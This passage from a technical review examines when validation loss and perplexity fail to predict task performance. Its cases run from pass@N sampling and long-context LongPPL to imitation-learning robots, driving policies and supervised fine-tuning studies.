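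On strings of up to 16 bits, checkpoints with lower loss were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on the long strings had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident. Most of the wrong choices therefore came from distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the training data.

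The formula shows why confidence raises the loss so much on unfamiliar data. A model that is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.95 has a loss of 1.23, higher than the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing and always gives both answers a probability of 0.5.

The experiment covers one training run on one artificial task. If accuracy on the long strings stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, much of the ranking among checkpoints would be chance, which can't be ruled out from the correlation alone. The loss worked well on data that resembled the training data, as validation data usually does, so the result is mainly a warning about using loss to compare models on unfamiliar data.

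### Sampling many answers

Confidence has a different cost when a program can sample many answers and check them. A proof checker can pick out the one valid proof among thousands of attempts, for example. If a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of p, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a single question, raising p improves both the loss and pass@N. With several questions, the two can disagree.

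| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer, question 1 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the correct answer, question 2 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Average loss | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Pass@1 | 16% | 50% |
| Pass@100 | 93% | 78% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better with one attempt, but A does better with 100. On question 1, B's higher probability lowers the loss by 1.19 but doesn't improve pass@100, because A is already almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts. On question 2, B's lower probability raises the loss by only 0.92 but cuts the chance of success within 100 attempts from 87% to 55%.

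Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found a similar trade-off during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 8B with ordinary cross-entropy on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on another 500. The model had to give its answer without any reasoning.

| Passes over the training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
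|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single answers improved with every pass through the training data, while results with 256 or more samples got worse. A 70-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern, with pass@4,000 falling from 84.2% to 65.9%. Overconfidence caused the decline. As training continued, the 8-billion-parameter model gave increasing probability to its most likely answer to each test problem, although few of its most confident answers were correct. Sampling such a model again mostly produces the same wrong answer. Late in the first pass, further training on the easiest problems was already lowering pass@256.

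The loss that fell in this experiment was the training loss. Chen and colleagues report how many test problems the model solved but not its cross-entropy on the test answers, so they don't show that validation loss would have misled anyone. The held-out loss probably rose. The share of problems left unsolved after 4,000 attempts rose from 17.5% to 37%, while the average probability of the right answer rose by only three percentage points. A model that usually fails to find the right answer in 4,000 attempts gives that answer a probability below roughly 1 in 6,000, which means a loss of about 8.7 or more. If the held-out loss did rise, it would have been a better guide to pass@4,000 than pass@1 was.

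A high pass@4,000 also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at mathematics. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 4,000 attempts 98% of the time. On problems from the 2024 contest, the model's pass@4,000 fell from 80.5% after one pass to 35.8% after four. This drop shows that the model's answers had become much less varied, not that it had lost an ability to solve these problems.

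### Training for repeated sampling

The best level of confidence depends on how many answers the program will sample. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first has a 70% chance of being right and the second a 30% chance. With one sample, the model should always give the first answer. The best probability to give the first answer is 0.70 with two samples and 0.52 with ten. Cross-entropy is lowest at 0.70 regardless of the number of samples.

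Chen and colleagues therefore replaced cross-entropy with a loss that measures success over N samples:

ℓ = −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

When N is 1, F is always 1 and the method is ordinary training. For larger N, F shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, and is close to zero once p is well above 1/N. With N at 256, F is 0.88 when p is 0.001, 0.21 when p is 0.01 and 0.00003 when p is 0.05. Training then stops raising the probability of answers the model would find anyway and concentrates on those it would miss. DFT, the fine-tuning method that favours tokens the model already considers likely, does nearly the opposite.

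No single training N was best for every number of samples at test time. Models generally did best when the two numbers were close.

The problem was much milder when the training answers included worked solutions. With ordinary cross-entropy, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, and was 60.9% after five. An approximate version of the new loss raised the five-epoch result to 64.3% but lowered pass@1 from 9.9% to 7.8%. It also needed much more computation, because the model had to sample many solutions to estimate how likely it was to reach the right answer.

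Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to write formal proofs, where a checker can test every attempt. Applying the new loss to each step of a proof raised the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 37.4% to at most 39.5%, a difference that could easily be chance on a few hundred problems. Pooling the attempts of five models, trained with different amounts of exploration, solved 43.6%. A single ordinary model, sampled five times as often to match the total number of attempts, solved 39.5%, so part of the gain may come from using five different models.

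Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, extended the idea to other ways of using several answers. If p is the chance that one answer is correct and P is the chance that the whole procedure succeeds, they multiply the ordinary gradient by

w = (p / P) × dP/dp

For pass@N, this is the same as F. For majority voting, the approximation counts a vote as successful if at least k of the N answers are correct. If 4 of 16 votes are needed, a correct answer with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 3.0, while one with probability 0.5 gets only 0.11 because it will almost certainly win already. The approximation ignores whether the model's wrong answers are scattered or mostly the same, which also affects the vote.

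Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the method by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on MATH. Training for 64 samples raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. Training for majority voting raised accuracy with 64 votes from 23.9% to at most 26.2%, a small gain given standard errors of about two points on each figure. In reinforcement learning, the method raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%. They warn that the new weights can make training much noisier, especially when the weights are set for many samples.

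### A few decisive tokens in a long text

Averaging causes a separate problem in long texts. Suppose a 10,000-token contract contains 20 tokens that a model can predict only by using a definition from the first page. Model A gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9, and model B gives each 0.01. This raises B's average loss by only 0.009, so B can match A's average by giving the other 9,980 tokens probabilities about 1% higher than A does. The problem is the same as with unequal groups, except that the important group is tiny and unlabelled.

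*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. Most words are easy to predict from the few paragraphs before them.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, separated the tokens that matter from the rest using LongEval, a test in which a model must find a number in a long list of labelled lines. The standard reply contains the number and some routine wording, such as the name of the line. The table shows how two models did as the list grew.

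| Model and prompt length | Accuracy | Perplexity on the number | Perplexity on the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, 2,000 tokens | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B, 13,000 tokens | 54% | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| Yi-6B, 28,000 tokens | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B, 2,000 tokens | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B, 13,000 tokens | 56% | 1.54 | 2.14 |
| CLEX-7B, 28,000 tokens | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Perplexity on the number rose as accuracy fell, while perplexity on the routine wording hardly changed. Cross-entropy still measured the relevant skill when the researchers calculated it on the number's tokens.

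### Measuring perplexity on the tokens that need distant text

Ordinary documents don't come with their important tokens marked. Fang and colleagues find them with a strong reference model, which predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from only about the last 4,000 tokens. They keep a token if it meets two conditions:

ln p(token | full text) − ln p(token | recent text) > 2

ln p(token | full text) > −2

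The first condition requires the distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires the reference model to give the token a probability of at least 13.5%, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. On LongEval, the first measure alone identified the answer tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and the two together reached 98.2%. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the selected tokens only.

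The researchers calculated both kinds of perplexity for nine models on 50 long government reports. They compared the results with the models' scores on LongBench (questions, summaries and other tasks based on long documents), LongEval and RULER (artificial tests of finding and combining information). A good measure should have a correlation with these scores close to −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

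| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Ordinary perplexity put CLEX-7B and Yarn-7B second and third among the nine models. LongPPL put them last and second-to-last.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the tokenizers. The five models with the lowest ordinary perplexity all have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, while the other four have at least 64,000. Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, so comparing these groups by it isn't fair. LongPPL reduces this problem by matching the selected pieces of text across tokenizers. But even among the five models with small vocabularies, CLEX-7B and Yarn-7B moved from near the top to the bottom, so tokenizers don't explain the whole contrast.

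LongPPL depends heavily on how it selects tokens. Without the second condition, the correlation almost disappeared. When each model selected its own tokens, most of the scores were nearly identical, because a model that can't use distant text won't identify the tokens that depend on it. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) also found that LongPPL was often unstable on texts with fewer than ten selected tokens. LongPPL had no advantage on short reasoning texts either, where *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of it, and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

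*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides further support for LongPPL on long texts. The team continued training a 1.22-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,000 tokens. LongPPL fell along a predictable curve while RULER scores generally rose, and the benefits of longer training remained after fine-tuning.

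Ordinary perplexity can also track progress within a single training run. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Hunyuan-A13B's average perplexity on 64,000-token texts fell steadily as the model trained on more long documents and its abilities improved. The tokenizer and model design stay the same during such a run, and predictions of ordinary and decisive tokens can improve together. Ordinary perplexity is less reliable for comparing models that differ in how well they use distant text.

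Fang and colleagues also used the idea in training. Their LongCE loss multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the ratio of the token's probability given the full text to its probability given only recent text, capped at 5. After 200 steps of training on books, Llama 2 7B scored 46% on LongEval with LongCE and 24% with ordinary cross-entropy. On RULER the scores were 49.7 and 42.7. Training with LongCE took nearly 80% longer, because the model had to make both predictions for each token. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) found that 200 steps of LongCE raised Llama 3 8B's score on a version of LongBench from 25.5 to 32.9, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 29.1.

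### A proof about copying

Veličković and colleagues proved that a mistake can have almost no effect on an average taken over a long enough text. In their task, the model is given a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop mark and has to write out the same string. They showed that if a transformer confidently copies one string at every length, there are other strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity.

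The proof builds on a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to two texts of equal length that end in the same token. For any tolerance ε, there is a share δ, the same for every length, such that if the texts differ in at most that share of their tokens, the model's output probabilities differ by at most ε. Roughly, attention takes a weighted average over all earlier tokens, so a single token has less influence in a longer text.

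The theorem covers transformers in which each token can use only the tokens before it, as in nearly all language models. It also requires compact position encoding, which means that the numbers describing each token's position stay within fixed limits however long the text is. Most methods in current use meet this condition, including the widely used rotary encoding. The copying proof makes three further assumptions:

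- The model always outputs the more probable bit.
- The cost of a single wrong bit can't exceed some fixed limit.
- There is an endless string α such that the model copies every opening stretch of it correctly, giving each correct bit a probability above one half by a fixed margin.

Changing one of the first N bits of α gives a new N-bit string, β. If N is large enough, the two prompts differ by less than the share δ, so the model's predictions hardly change. It still assigns each bit of α a higher probability than the alternative, so when prompted with β it writes α and gets one bit wrong. Even if the loss on that bit is 10, it adds only 0.1 to the average loss over 100 bits and 0.001 over 10,000. If the model copies α with complete certainty, its loss on β approaches zero as the strings get longer, even though it always copies β incorrectly.

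The published proof has a small gap because it uses one fixed tolerance for all the other bits, so the difference in loss may not vanish as the strings get longer. Shrinking the tolerance with length, which the theorem allows, closes the gap. The proof also measures loss along the model's own output instead of using teacher forcing, but the two losses are equal if the changed bit is the last one.

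The result is similar when the program samples its output, if the model is confident enough. If each wrong bit has a probability of at most γ, the chance of an error in copying N bits of α is at most Nγ. For example, with 1,000 bits and γ = 0.0001, the chance is at most 10%. So when the strings are long enough for the theorem to apply tightly, the model will usually write α after either prompt.

This result shows that a very low loss on a long text can't guarantee a correct copy. It concerns one model on two inputs, so it does not show that a developer would choose the wrong one of two models. It also gives no practical figure for how long the strings must be, since δ depends on the model.

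Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose language model from Google. They compared a string of zeros with a string of the same length that ended in a 1. As the strings grew, the predictions and losses for the two became more similar, and the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply.

Gemma's results were noisy because it sometimes tried to start a new line or end its reply too early. A long row of zeros also tests counting, since the model has to write the right number of zeros before the 1. Changing one bit in a varied string would show more clearly whether the model fails at copying rather than counting.

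Pasten and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a simpler test. They gave several language models a row of 190 zeros and asked for the next symbol, then changed one randomly chosen zero before the last position. None of the models changed its prediction in 100 trials. Changes had the most effect near the end and almost none near the start. Sensitivity rose markedly when they used a form of attention that becomes sharper as the text gets longer, so that a single token can keep its influence. The theorem may not apply to a model with that kind of attention, but a single wrong bit would still add very little to the model's average loss over a long text.

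## Imitation learning for robots and driving

Li and Jiang's chess models learned to imitate people's moves, then had to play on from positions that their own moves had produced. Engineers train many robots and driving systems the same way, from recordings of a person doing the task. The trained model, called a policy, receives camera images and other sensor readings and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. Most of these actions are continuous numbers, so the validation loss is often the average squared or absolute difference between the policy's action and the person's, instead of cross-entropy. Several studies have found that policies with low error on held-out recordings did badly when they controlled the car or robot.

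### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes 40 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A policy with a 0.2% chance of a mistake at each step has a 92% chance of completing the task (0.998^40). If the chance of a mistake is 1%, that falls to 67% (0.99^40). An increase of 0.8 percentage points in the error rate per step therefore raises the failure rate from 8% to 33%.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky. In practice, a mistake often leads to a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. Li and Jiang gave the same explanation for the sudden breakdowns in their models' chess games. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell of how much damage this can do. Let ε be the policy's error rate in situations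 that the expert encountered, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake spoils every step from then on. If ε is the same at each step, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it spoils T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives

expected spoiled steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The general bound, when the error rate can vary between steps, is εT². With 40 steps and an error rate of 1%, the sum is 8.2 spoiled steps, compared with 0.4 if each mistake affected only its own step.

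Validation loss can rank two policies wrongly when they differ in how well they recover from mistakes. If both recover equally badly, the one that makes fewer mistakes is still better, even though mistakes compound. Over 40 steps, a policy that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but always corrects it at the next step spoils about 0.4 steps on average, while one that makes a mistake on only 0.2% of steps but never recovers can spoil 1.6. Recordings of an expert contain few situations that follow a bad mistake, so the loss on them hardly measures recovery.

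Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, collects those missing situations. The policy controls the robot, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct actions, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches, and the expert could limit the damage from any one mistake to u steps, the total damage over a task of T steps is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case DAgger is no better than ordinary imitation. For example, it can't help much if nobody could recover from the mistakes.

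Later theory suggests that whether errors compound depends on the kind of action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies policies trained with cross-entropy to imitate an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. It proves a bound on how much whole runs can differ from the expert's, and the bound doesn't depend on the length of the run. But robot arms and steering wheels need continuous actions, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some simple control problems with such actions, a policy's error when it runs can grow exponentially with the length of the run, relative to its error on the expert's data.

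### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well prediction error correlates with driving performance. They trained 45 models to predict steering angles in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved each one at several points in training. Each driving test consisted of 25 trips through traffic. The table shows how strongly error correlated with the share of trips completed in an unfamiliar town. A value of 1 would be a perfect correlation.

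| Validation data | Error measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Forward camera | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Forward camera | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Forward camera | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Forward camera, with disturbed steering | Squared error | 0.54 |
| Three cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |

The two extra cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side, so their images resembled what a car sees after drifting off course. Disturbing the expert's steering also added examples of recovery. Both changes made the error a better predictor of how well the car drove, as one would expect if ordinary recordings contain few examples of recovery.

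The correlations include only the half of the models with the lower error, and leaving out the weakest models tends to reduce a correlation. Still, of two models with similar error, one completed most trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such brief mistakes barely affect the average error.

Codevilla and colleagues also varied one setting at a time, such as the amount of data or the depth of the network. The model with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons. They identified the best driver in 10 of the 12 by counting how often the predicted steering angle was off by at least 10% of the correct one.

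### Choosing a robot's checkpoint by validation loss

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, found much larger failures when they used validation loss to choose a checkpoint. Their study, known as robomimic, trained simulated robots on 200 demonstrations per task. In the Square task, an arm has to fit a square nut over a rod, and in Transport, one arm has to pass a hammer to another. They tested every saved checkpoint 50 times and averaged the results over three training runs. These are the success rates of a recurrent policy, which remembers earlier observations.

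| Task and input | Checkpoint with lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, object positions | 7.3% | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Square, camera images | 35.3% | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| Transport, object positions | 4.0% | 59.3% | 71.3% |
| Transport, camera images | 0.0% | 58.7% | 72.0% |

The best checkpoint's score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of 30 or 40 noisy results. The last checkpoint wasn't chosen for its score, and it still beat the one with the lowest validation loss by 29 to 67 percentage points. More validation data didn't help. When Mandlekar and colleagues held out 30% of the Square demonstrations instead of 10%, the checkpoint with the lowest loss succeeded 2.7% of the time and the best one 80.7%.

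The validation loss reached its minimum early and then rose, while the robot's success rate kept improving. A developer who took the rise for ordinary overfitting and kept the early checkpoint would have lost most of the robot's ability. Overconfidence may explain the rise, though Mandlekar and colleagues did not test this. The policy outputs a range of likely actions, and if that range becomes too narrow during training, the loss can rise even while the policy's preferred actions improve. When Mandlekar and colleagues ran the robot, they replaced the learned width of the range with almost zero, so too narrow a range would not have hurt performance.

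Choosing checkpoints by loss can also distort comparisons between methods. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) repeated an experiment on ACT, a policy that predicts a long sequence of actions at once, with and without an extra encoder. On a simulated task with a cube, the version with the encoder succeeded 4.4 percentage points more often at the final checkpoints, but 4.1 points less often at the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss. The loss included an additional term when the encoder was present, so the two versions' checkpoints were not chosen by the same criterion.

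### Causal confusion

Giving a policy more information can improve its predictions and worsen its behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts braking well on held-out recordings, because the human driver's braking turns the light on. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the light won't brake.

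A policy's own previous action can mislead it in the same way. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 99 frames of video and pulls away on the 100th. A policy that ignores the light and assigns a probability of 0.99 to repeating its previous action has an average loss of 0.056. Another policy uses the light and assigns a probability of 0.93 to the correct action in every frame, for a loss of 0.073. The first policy has the lower loss, but if each policy takes its most probable action, only the second pulls away.

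De Haan and colleagues tested this in the video game Pong by displaying the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. The policy given the number had a lower validation loss than one without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, which compared two policies that were identical except that one received the car's recent path.

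| Input | Validation measure | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The original table calls the validation measure perplexity, but perplexity can't be below 1, so the figures may be average losses. Lower is better for both measures, yet the policy with the lower value drove worse. Collision counts varied widely, so how much worse it drove is uncertain.

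History sometimes helps. In robomimic, the recurrent policy succeeded at the Transport task 71.3% of the time, compared with 17.3% for a policy without memory. But when Mandlekar and colleagues also gave the recurrent policy the speed of the robot's hand and fingers, its success rate fell to 8.7%. Causal confusion could explain the drop, because speed reveals a lot about the previous action, but they suggest that the policy overfit to unnecessary information.

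De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then run it with different subsets and keep the inputs that lead to good results. On two simple control tasks, this took only tens of trial runs. The runs are needed because the recordings alone don't show which inputs the expert was responding to. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids trial runs by assuming that the previous action is the misleading input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that such specialised fixes work on other forms of the problem. It describes causal confusion as still a hazard, including for recent robot models that largely ignore changes to their instructions.

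### Low error from an arm that never moves

Many newer policies are vision-language-action models. They start from a network pretrained on images and text, and output robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested two of them, SmolVLA and π0.5, alongside ACT and Diffusion Policy. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained the policies on 12 to 200 demonstrations, held out another 25, and ran 82 checkpoints on the real arm for a total of 930 attempts.

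For each type of policy, checkpoints with lower action error on the held-out demonstrations tended to succeed more often. But more training data both lowers the error and raises the success rate, so the two would be correlated even if the error added no information beyond the amount of data. The table shows how much of each correlation the amount of data explains. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.

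| Policy | All checkpoints | Expected from amount of data alone | Checkpoints with equal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The error was therefore no more useful than the number of demonstrations each policy had trained on. But Cowling ran most checkpoints only ten times, so small differences between policies trained on the same data would have been hard to detect.

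Ranking the policies by error almost exactly reversed their ranking by success rate. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. The comparison is partly unfair, because Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on the next 24 steps and ACT on the next 100, and distant steps are harder to predict. Cowling scored both SmolVLA and π0.5 on 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, they had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. The error didn't reflect this large difference in success, but the two errors are too close to show a reversed ranking.

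Nearly all of the difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its starting position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's attempts and 96% of Diffusion Policy's, but never with π0.5 or ACT. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%, and SmolVLA's error became a good predictor of success (correlation −0.81).

Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the person controlling the arm always moved it eventually. The recordings began with a short pause, when holding still was the correct prediction, so a policy that tended to stay still did well on those frames. When Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, Diffusion Policy's success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70. Its validation error got slightly worse, although the two versions used different validation frames. The tests were also run in dimmer light than the demonstrations,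 and in brighter light the original Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2.

The training loss was even less useful than the action error. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing random noise from demonstrated actions, and their loss averages the errors over every level of noise. On held-out demonstrations, this loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose two- to fivefold. Over the same period, with 200 demonstrations, the error in the actions the policies produced after removing the noise fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through. Cowling tested only the final checkpoints on the arm, so it is unknown whether success rose as the actions became more accurate.

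### Measuring error at the moments that matter

Much of a robot's movement can vary without affecting the result. An arm can carry a bottle along many paths, but it has to grip the bottle in the right place. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures error only during critical moments, such as gripping an object or lining it up with a target. An AI agent finds these moments in the recordings. The method also averages overlapping predictions, as the robot's software does when it runs, and does not penalise small differences in timing.

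They compared this measure with ordinary squared error on 27 vision-language-action models, running each one 240 times across 12 simulated tasks. Across all the models, the rank correlation with success was −0.87 for the new measure and −0.61 for ordinary squared error. Measuring error only at critical moments accounted for most of the improvement. The table shows some of the models, with errors in thousandths. The last two rows come from a separate series that varied the amount of training data.

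| Model | Success | Ordinary error | Error at critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 53.3% | 6.69 | 2.61 |
| X-VLA | 27.5% | 5.87 | 2.77 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 24.6% | 8.11 | 3.31 |
| X-VLA, 20% of the data | 10.8% | 5.58 | 3.05 |
| X-VLA, all the data | 18.8% | 6.02 | 2.91 |

Of the 27 models, the one trained on 20% of the data had the lowest ordinary error, but it succeeded only about a fifth as often as π0.5, which ranked best on the new measure. However, ordinary error correctly ranked five checkpoints from different stages of training, falling from 8.51 to 5.87 as success rose from 7.5% to 27.5%.

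Huang and colleagues then tested policies on a real arm, with four in each comparison. For pouring water in unfamiliar surroundings, the new measure ranked all four correctly, while the policy with the lowest ordinary error was the second-best. For unplugging a charger in unfamiliar surroundings, the policy that scored best on both measures was the worst of the four. Different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations for the charger task, so a policy could have a high error simply because it moved in a different style.

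Other searches for a better measure have had limited success. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) used held-out recordings to calculate 67 measures for policies controlling a robot hand. Five reliably tracked success at inserting an object, but only among 21 checkpoints of one type of policy, and all five in effect measured how smoothly the hand moved. None tracked how often the hand picked the object up, possibly because those failures begin when the hand first touches the object, and a recording can't reproduce that contact for a new policy.

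Measures that estimate the results of actions have predicted real success better. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a test of 15 grasping policies with real success rates between 17% and 91%. SoftOPC, which uses learned estimates of whether actions will lead to success, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those rates. The survey also covers SIMPLER, a set of simulations built to look like real robots' surroundings. Across six checkpoints, success in simulation had an average correlation of 0.92 with success on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for squared error on recordings. Simulation tests a policy on the results of its own actions, but Huang and colleagues point out that building a simulation for each new task takes time and expertise.

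## How often validation loss ranks models wrongly

Researchers reported most of the cases so far because validation loss had failed, so the cases don't show how often it fails. Studies that compare loss with task results over many runs give a better idea of that. In these studies, loss usually separates good models from bad ones when the runs differ mainly in size, amount of data or learning rate. It is much less reliable for choosing between two good models, predicting a single task, or comparing runs with different training data or methods.

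### A study of 224 fine-tuning runs

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, on data from four business customers, for tasks they call security, leasing, support and docs. They varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). They also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training small matrices added to them.

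This produced 224 runs, and testing each run on all four tasks gave 896 pairs of a run and a task. GPT-5.5 graded answers to 200 test examples per task. The main comparison uses only the 220 pairs in which a run was tested on the task it was trained on and produced usable answers.

Within each combination of model and fine-tuning method, runs with lower loss tended to score higher. The rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen to −0.88 for LoRA on Qwen. If losses and scores roughly follow bell curves, the run with the lower loss would be the better of two about 63% of the time at −0.38 and 85% of the time at −0.88. When the researchers also split the runs by task, the correlation was negative in 14 of 16 groups. The two exceptions had only eight runs each, with very similar losses.

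O'Neill and colleagues conclude that choosing by loss is sound when the model, data and fine-tuning method stay the same. But the higher correlations are probably due in part to easy comparisons. The learning rates for LoRA covered a hundredfold range, and the highest one made some runs unstable. A measure that only detected badly chosen learning rates would do well on such a set, but it wouldn't help a developer choose among the good ones.

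The test also favours loss as a predictor, because the training examples were answers that a model had revised until they passed the customer's evaluation, and the same evaluation later graded the runs. A model that predicts these answers well is already imitating answers that pass. On ordinary data, with flawed or inconsistent examples, the correlation between loss and evaluation results could easily be weaker.

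Loss ranked models much less reliably across model families. For nine Qwen and Llama models tested before fine-tuning, the correlation between loss and score was only −0.35, although it was negative within each family on every task. On some tasks, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size but scored worse. O'Neill and colleagues see this as a gap between how well a model fits text and how well it behaves. Part of it may come from the families' different tokenizers, which make their losses per token hard to compare.

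### Flatness at equal loss

Liu and colleagues had linked flatness to better results at equal pretraining loss, so O'Neill and colleagues tested whether flatness could explain the remaining differences. They estimated sharpness from the average squared size of the gradient, which equals the sum of second derivatives when a model fits its data well. This estimate predicted task scores less well than loss did in all four combinations of model and method. For full fine-tuning of Llama, sharper runs even tended to score higher.

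Among pairs of runs whose losses differed by at most 0.01, the flatter run scored higher in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group, which is a hint of an effect. The highest share, 17 of 22 pairs for full fine-tuning of Qwen, has a reported p-value of about 0.008. But the 32 runs in that group can form at most 16 pairs without reusing a run, so some runs must appear in more than one pair, and the p-value is too low.

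Flatness was a better predictor than validation loss of how much general ability a model kept. The researchers compared eight Qwen models, fine-tuned with either AdamW or a newer optimiser, Muon. The correlation with scores on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, was −0.71 for sharpness and −0.36 for validation loss. Muon produced the flatter model and the higher IFEval score on all four tasks, so some other effect of Muon could also explain the result. Muon's validation loss was at most 0.012 lower than AdamW's, and its scores on the customers' tasks were about the same.

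### Choosing the number of passes

Validation loss ranked models less accurately when O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of passes over 5,000 training examples. In every group, loss reached its minimum after about two passes and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Task scores held steady or improved over those later passes. Growing overconfidence could produce this pattern.

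Stopping after two passes would still have made sense for anyone who cared about more than the training task. When Qwen was fully fine-tuned on the support data, its IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. Validation loss was a poor guide to performance on the task, but it happened to be lower at the checkpoint that had kept more general ability.

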